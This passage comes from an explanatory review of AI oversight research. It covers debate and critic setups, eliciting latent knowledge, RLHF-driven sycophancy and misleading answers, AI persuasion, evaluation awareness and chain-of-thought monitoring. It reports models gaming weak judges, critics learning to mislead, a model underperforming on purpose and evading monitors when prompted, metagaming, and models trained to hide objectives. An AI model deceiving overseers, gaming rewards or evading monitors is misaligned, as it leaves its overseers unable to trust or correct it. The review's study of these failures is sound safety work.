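Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. The share it approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in the pairs that improved. This helps in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain, so extra computing time alone does not explain the critic's benefit.

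Rebuttals made little difference in the pairs that improved, where judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. A helpline could therefore try a single critique of each answer before a longer debate. But Elasky and colleagues tested only the labels and did not train a model on them.

### People outside their expertise

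In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses 399 of that study's answers to questions about factual knowledge. People were right most often when they did not talk to the model, and each extra turn of conversation was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of a correct answer.

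This suggests that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 per cent of the questions, and the model is right about 70 per cent of the rest. A person who defers to the model on the rest scores 82 per cent, better than either alone, without catching any of its mistakes on unfamiliar questions. The pattern doesn't prove that people did this, because harder questions may also take more turns. The reanalysis found no such pattern for questions about long stories, where people had too little time to read the story and couldn't use this strategy.

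The same researchers then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, and half of them also read its arguments for both possible answers. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who didn't read the arguments were right 69 per cent of the time. People who read them were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not measurably different from GPT-3.5 alone.

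The main experiment had 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each judged 48 answers from GPT-4 on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that most but not all of the answers were right, and the true share was 75 per cent. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers.

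The group with this guidance was right 73 per cent of the time and the group without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants did about 1,700 hours of research in total, but neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4.

Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support. But someone without legal or surgical training may not know where to look. If 20 minutes of research exposed one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise a person's confidence from 75 per cent to only 79 per cent.

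The guidance was also of mixed quality. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

People did better with debate in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants chose which statement in a pair they believed, read a debate with three turns for each side, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general subject, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

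The five experiments involved 507 people. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy condition, where participants questioned a single copy of Claude that defended an assigned statement, accuracy did not measurably change (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). The group sizes, inferred from the percentages, were 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy.

The gain from debate is statistically significant but may overstate the benefit. The debate group started well below 50 per cent, so some of the rise could be a return towards that level, and its final accuracy of 57.6 per cent among 92 people is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which suggests that collecting separate verdicts is better.

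### AI judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues also had eight AI models judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they learned little from the debates. They remained far more accurate than the people, even though debate had improved the people's judgments more.

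In another test, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about the general subject. Among judges given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. The models may have treated these instructions as contradictory, since the prompt told them both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

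Panels of identical AI judges tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority switched to the wrong answer 25.8 per cent of the time when they had been given the true belief, while those given the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7 per cent of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, though the difference was clear only with seven judges. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably improve accuracy, as one would expect when judges make the same mistakes.

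### Training against a weak judge

In training, a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate prevents this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the share in favour was the reward.

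In the comparison condition, the judge read only the solution. In the debate condition, the same model also learned to write critiques, and the critic's reward was the share of verdicts against the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. With a critic, the judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small gain of two points, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

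The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. They report that Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate training made solutions more accurate while critics learned to mislead the judge.

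The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of debate compensated for this. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add little, but their debaters weren't trained against the judge, and a rebuttal may be more useful once a critic has learned to make misleading objections.

Another experiment, also published on a forum, used a small image classifier as the judge and showed it only 4 of a picture's 36 squares. When the judge had been trained on random squares, a single adviser could choose squares that supported a wrong answer. As the adviser got better at choosing squares, its own answers became less accurate by 3 to 23 percentage points, while accuracy under debate stayed fairly steady. But debate did little better than averaging the judge's answers over random squares. Once the researchers trained the judge on squares chosen by an adviser or debaters,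 using a single adviser worked about as well as debate. Some of debate's apparent advantage may therefore come from using judges that aren't prepared for selective evidence.

### What the judge can do with the help

| Judge | What the judge could check | Comparison | Effect of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models | A few facts from a hidden text | Debate without queries | Worse with one to five queries |
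| Weaker AI models | The whole problem and solution | Open consultancy | Better in three of five pairs |
| 106 people without expertise | Anything online, except AI systems | The same research without guidance | No measurable change |
| People in the main debate condition | Only the arguments in the debate | Their own earlier answers | Better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, during training | The whole problem and solution | Training without a critic | Slightly better, and more stable |

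Access to evidence alone doesn't explain these results, because the freelancers could search the internet and gained nothing from the guidance, while people who saw only a debate improved. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. A critic can also help a judge who has all the evidence by pointing out a fault the judge can confirm.

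The kind of check matters too. In some experiments with hidden stories, debaters could use quotations that had been verified against the text. The judge could then trust the wording, even if the debater's argument from it was wrong. The Llama fact-checker had to interpret a new statement each time, which made errors more likely. If a helpline lets its pharmacist make only a few checks, it would do better to supply the exact sentence from a reference work than another model's "yes" or "no".

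### As the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight will work when the system is much more capable than its overseer. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has rating E<sub>G</sub> in a particular game and the opposing system has rating E<sub>H</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

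$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models.

The debate experiments used 20 questions from each of four standard tests. Two models argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and a third judged without seeing any source text. On three of the tests, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better at persuading the judge of a wrong answer. On the fourth, ability made little difference to performance in either role. This is encouraging for debate because the judge gains from greater ability, while the debaters' improvements largely cancel out.

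The researchers then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in general rating, they estimated the success rate of the best chain for debate and three other games:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden enemy in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
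| Spotting deliberately hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading because random play almost never wins the other games, while a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimate of 51.7 per cent is therefore barely better than chance. It is also an extrapolation from models whose general ratings spanned only 274 points, and it assumes that the measured trends continue in a straight line. The debaters were also following instructions to defend an assigned answer. Engels and colleagues point out that more advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes.

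## What limited oversight cannot detect

Some faults have no effect on the verdicts, so studying the verdicts more closely won't reveal them, even though better judges and well-designed debates can make each verdict more reliable.

There are at most 2<sup>n</sup> possible sequences of n yes-no replies, so developers can use the replies to sort the systems they might be dealing with into at most 2<sup>n</sup> groups, whatever rule they use to interpret them. The replies do not distinguish between systems in the same group.

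Suppose two answerers, f and g, give the same answers to all the questions x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> that the overseer checks. If v(x, a) is the verdict on answer a to question x, then

$$v(x_i, f(x_i)) = v(x_i, g(x_i)) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Even an expert overseer cannot distinguish two answerers that give the same replies to every checked question, even if they differ on every other question. Choosing each question based on earlier replies doesn't help. Both answerers get the same first question and the same verdict, so the overseer asks both the same second question, and so on. Random mistakes by the overseer are equally likely to affect either answerer.

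At the helpline, which answers the verdicts cover matters more than how many bits they contain. A hundred verdicts can form 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, patterns, far more than the number of faults anyone could list, but they concern only 100 answers. Each of the other 9,900 could be right or wrong, which makes 2<sup>9,900</sup> possibilities, all consistent with the same verdicts. Choosing the 100 answers at random makes it unlikely that a large share of the rest are wrong, but it can't show that any particular unread answer is right, and neither could a page of comments on each of the 100.

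### Errors that the overseer shares

Reading an answer doesn't help an overseer who is mistaken about the facts. Suppose the maximum dose of a drug fell last month and the pharmacist checking the answers hasn't heard. The pharmacist will approve an answer that gives the old limit and reject one that gives the new limit.

Now suppose the pharmacist has misconceptions about 4 per cent of questions and makes no other mistakes. An answerer that always tells the truth gets a yes 96 per cent of the time. One that always reports what the pharmacist believes gets a yes every time, so training on the pharmacist's verdicts favours the second answerer.

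The wider problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, is how to get an AI system to report the information it has about things its overseers can't observe. Christiano and two colleagues described it in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planning program looks for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Tampering with the cameras would produce such footage. A person watching it would see only happy people, even though the model may contain the information that someone has tampered with the cameras.

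*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the two kinds of system that the report contrasted. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would infer from limited evidence. At the helpline, the answerer might have access to a year of a patient's messages, while the pharmacist sees only the latest. The answerer might estimate a 90 per cent chance that her kidneys are failing, while someone who read only the latest message might estimate 10 per cent. A direct translator would warn her, and a human simulator would tell her that her kidneys are probably fine.

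Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a mathematical form. Let Y be the thing someone asks about, o what the system observes, and P<sub>A</sub> the probabilities that represent its beliefs. An answer a is honest if

$$P_A(Y=a \mid o) \ge P_A(Y=y \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible } y.$$

An honest system gives its own best guess, which may be wrong. The researchers prove that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers might therefore hope to produce honesty by rewarding true answers.

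Correct training labels don't settle how a system will answer questions outside the training set. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and every label used in training is right. A system could learn to report either whether a program is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. Both kinds of report match every training label. They differ only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, where the engineer most needs help.

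Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this. First, suppose the overseer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If a training method has no other reason to prefer one fully capable system to another, it may produce the one that predicts the overseer. Second, suppose the overseer does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern the system can learn. An honest system then earns less than the maximum, so every fully capable system predicts the overseer instead. (The pharmacist's random slips don't have this effect, because no system can learn to predict them.)

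The first result doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome, and "fully capable" means acting optimally in every situation, which no existing system does. The proofs also assume that the system and its overseers use the same concepts to describe the world. Under those assumptions, though, feedback that depends only on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even if it is always correct.

### Proposals for eliciting what a system knows

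Sometimes better tools let the overseer observe the hidden fact. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with Neptune. Astronomers inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A blood test would settle the question about the patient's kidneys, and a verdict given after the test could reward the right answer. But the helpline can't test everyone who writes in, and developers will never be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

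Other proposals draw on information already in the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* summarises earlier work in which models could often estimate whether their own answers were right, and larger models did so better. Other researchers looked for directions in a model's internal activity that separate true statements from false ones, without giving the search program labels. Both lines of work suggest that a model may contain useful information that is missing from its answers. Neither ensures that a detector has found truth rather than something that usually accompanies it, which was the fault in the eight lie detectors described earlier.

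The paper proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight was, then asking it in use for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. At the helpline, developers might label some verdicts as quick glances, some as four-minute checks and some as hour-long reviews by two specialists. The model could learn how verdicts change as the checking improves and extend the trend. This might work for mistakes that people make less often when they take more care. But if the specialists share the pharmacist's misconception, the trend points to the wrong answer.

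None of these methods has solved the problem. The Alignment Forum describes it as open, and Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, though their impossibility result does not rule out methods that inspect a model's internals.

### Training against the verdicts

Training can also make hidden faults more common. In a widely used form of training on human feedback, developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model. If β is the strength of the standard penalty, the ideal result of training for two possible answers a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> is

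$$\frac{\pi(a_1)}{\pi(a_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(a_1)}{\pi_0(a_2)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta},$$

where π<sub>0</sub> and π are the probabilities before and after training, and r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the rewards.

Suppose, using invented figures, that on difficult questions the pharmacist approves 80 per cent of confident wrong answers and 70 per cent of cautious right ones. Before training, the helpline gives a confident wrong answer 20 per cent of the time and a cautious right one otherwise. If the reward is the chance of approval and β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. The share of right answers falls from 80 to 35 per cent, while approval rises from 72 to 76 per cent. If β is 0.025 instead, only 7 per cent of answers are right and approval reaches 79 per cent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in people's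 preferences carries through to the trained model in this way.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

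Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The models gave correct answers about as often after training as before, but people approved more of their answers.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
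| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In the first row, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59 per cent to 35 per cent. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

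These results are weaker than they first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding convincing. When they ran roughly the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

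A repeat of the general-preferences experiment used the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. With the shortened stories brought back, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still didn't rise at its expense. The newer model or one of the smaller changes must therefore explain part of the difference.

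Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or test the other two settings, though they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and point out that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they object that the 2024 experiments give little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

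This flaw still matters when an overseer can read very little. A reward model that judges an argument without access to the story is like a pharmacist who judges advice without the patient's record. Training on either one's judgments can reward an answer for how it sounds but not for whether it fits the facts.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase. On a test about selling products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. A pharmacist might approve a misleading answer because every sentence in it is correct.

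### Persuading the overseer

People might catch more errors if they could question the system, but conversation also gives it more chances to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities measured how persuasive AI is in conversation, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, June 2026).

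In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems changed people's views by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI average.

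In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21.3p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6p.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. If the pharmacist takes four minutes to check each claim, that reduces the checking time from about two and a half hours to 48 minutes.

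The participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted changes in attitude better than the number of accurate ones. These are correlations, so they don't prove that adding false claims would make an argument more persuasive.

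It is uncertain how well these results apply to overseers. The participants judged policies they might reasonably disagree about, and nobody asked them to check the facts. A pharmacist with a reference book is more likely to resist a false claim about a dose. The effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But the pharmacist gives a verdict straight away, and developers may have trained several new models on it before the effect wears off.

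A length limit gives the overseer less to check, but it has the same drawback as the 150-word limit on critics in debate training.

### Behaviour that differs under test

The pharmacist's tests are also less informative if the answerer can tell them from patients' questions, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 language models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance.

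The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (guessing gives 0.5). Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each family of closed models, the newest scored best. A 2025 study had reported AUCs of up to 0.83, but on different transcripts.

These scores show what models can do when asked, but not whether they think about tests unprompted or behave differently because of them. Small differences between models may also be misleading, because which model wrote a real conversation accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly.

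Other evidence comes from what models write while they work. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. These are minimum figures, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it. Several groups have also changed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed too. This is better evidence than the remarks that recognising a test affects behaviour.

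Testing is weaker, but still useful, when the AI can recognise some of the test questions. Suppose the helpline's answerer makes a certain mistake on 2 per cent of the questions it classifies as real, never makes it on questions it classifies as tests, and recognises 80 per cent of tests. Each test question then has a 0.4 per cent chance of exposing the mistake. A test of a thousand independent questions would miss the mistake about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about two times in a billion if the answerer couldn't recognise tests.

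The pharmacist's sampled checks avoid the problem if the developers choose which answers to check after the system has given them, when it can no longer change its behaviour. But developers can't wait until a real patient is in danger to find out how the system responds to a rare emergency, so they still need artificial tests.

One compromise is to take a real conversation and have the system under test write a new final reply. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages, but the model family that wrote the original still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test.

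OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" when a model discusses, in its written reasoning, how people will grade, reward or monitor it. The company revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to emphasise that its measurements cover only metagaming that the model writes down. The company also added that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

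### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can get more information for oversight by examining more than answers and verdicts. This may help if the answerer has learned the correct dose but gives the one the pharmacist expects, but it won't help if the answerer has learned the same wrong dose as the pharmacist and has no better information.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the answerer writes there that the dose limit fell last month but that the pharmacist will expect the old figure, a reader can find the error in an answer the pharmacist approved. In tests across 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring models' reasoning was far more effective than monitoring their outputs alone. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI also reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which made such monitoring seem more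 dependable.

GPT-6 Astra weakened that reassurance in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning was less likely to contain information that would reveal misbehaviour. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Forkast, a news site, gives OpenAI's scores for this ability as 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra.

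When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. The evasion findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do this but not how often it does. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as saying that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations.

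OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is encouraging if the flags didn't depend on the model's reasoning. If they did, some of the decrease could be because misbehaviour had become harder to spot. A system that misbehaved just as often but was half as likely to be caught would also receive half as many flags.

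A change in model design could make written reasoning even less useful. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes the next piece of text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared other companies would take the technique further and eventually build models whose reasoning people couldn't read at all.

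Even readable reasoning can take a lot of work to check, because it can be much longer than the answer. An AI monitor could read it in the pharmacist's place. But if developers train the answerer to produce reasoning that the monitor approves, it may learn to make its reasoning look harmless, just as training on verdicts can teach it to make answers look right.

### Inspecting internals and asking for admissions

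A model's internal activity may contain information that the model doesn't write down. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a detector that looks for such information. The probe had achieved an AUC of 0.993 at identifying when a specially trained model would produce deliberately flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers in their experiment. Although the faulty set-up may have affected this result too, the result shows why success on planted faults is weak evidence that a probe will detect accidental ones.

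Auditors can combine inspection with other methods. At Anthropic, four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) so that others could test their methods on it. In these exercises, researchers can measure whether an audit succeeded because they know the correct answer. An auditor of the helpline's answerer would have no known answer to check against and might not know whether there was anything to find.

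Inspecting a model's internals can also bring back the problem of shared errors. To build a detector of wrong doses, developers might label examples using the pharmacist's judgments. If the pharmacist is mistaken about some of them, the detector may learn to identify what the pharmacist believes. Even if every label is right, developers can't tell from the labels whether the detector has learned to identify what is true or what the pharmacist believes, because the two agree on every example. Outsiders also usually can't inspect the internals of closed models.

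Developers could also train the answerer to follow each answer with a separate report of any rule it had broken or any claim it had reason to doubt. They would reward the report for its accuracy, regardless of the answer's quality, so that admitting a fault would not reduce the system's reward. Models that can estimate whether their answers are right would have something useful to report. The pharmacist could learn exactly what to look up from one sentence, such as "I assumed that the tablets were 25 mg".

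Somebody has to judge whether an answerer's reports of its own faults are accurate. Developers can reward an answerer for admitting that it guessed a tablet's strength if a pharmacist can later confirm that the tablet was 50 mg. When nobody can check, an answerer that admits only the faults its overseers could have found gets the same reward as one that admits them all.
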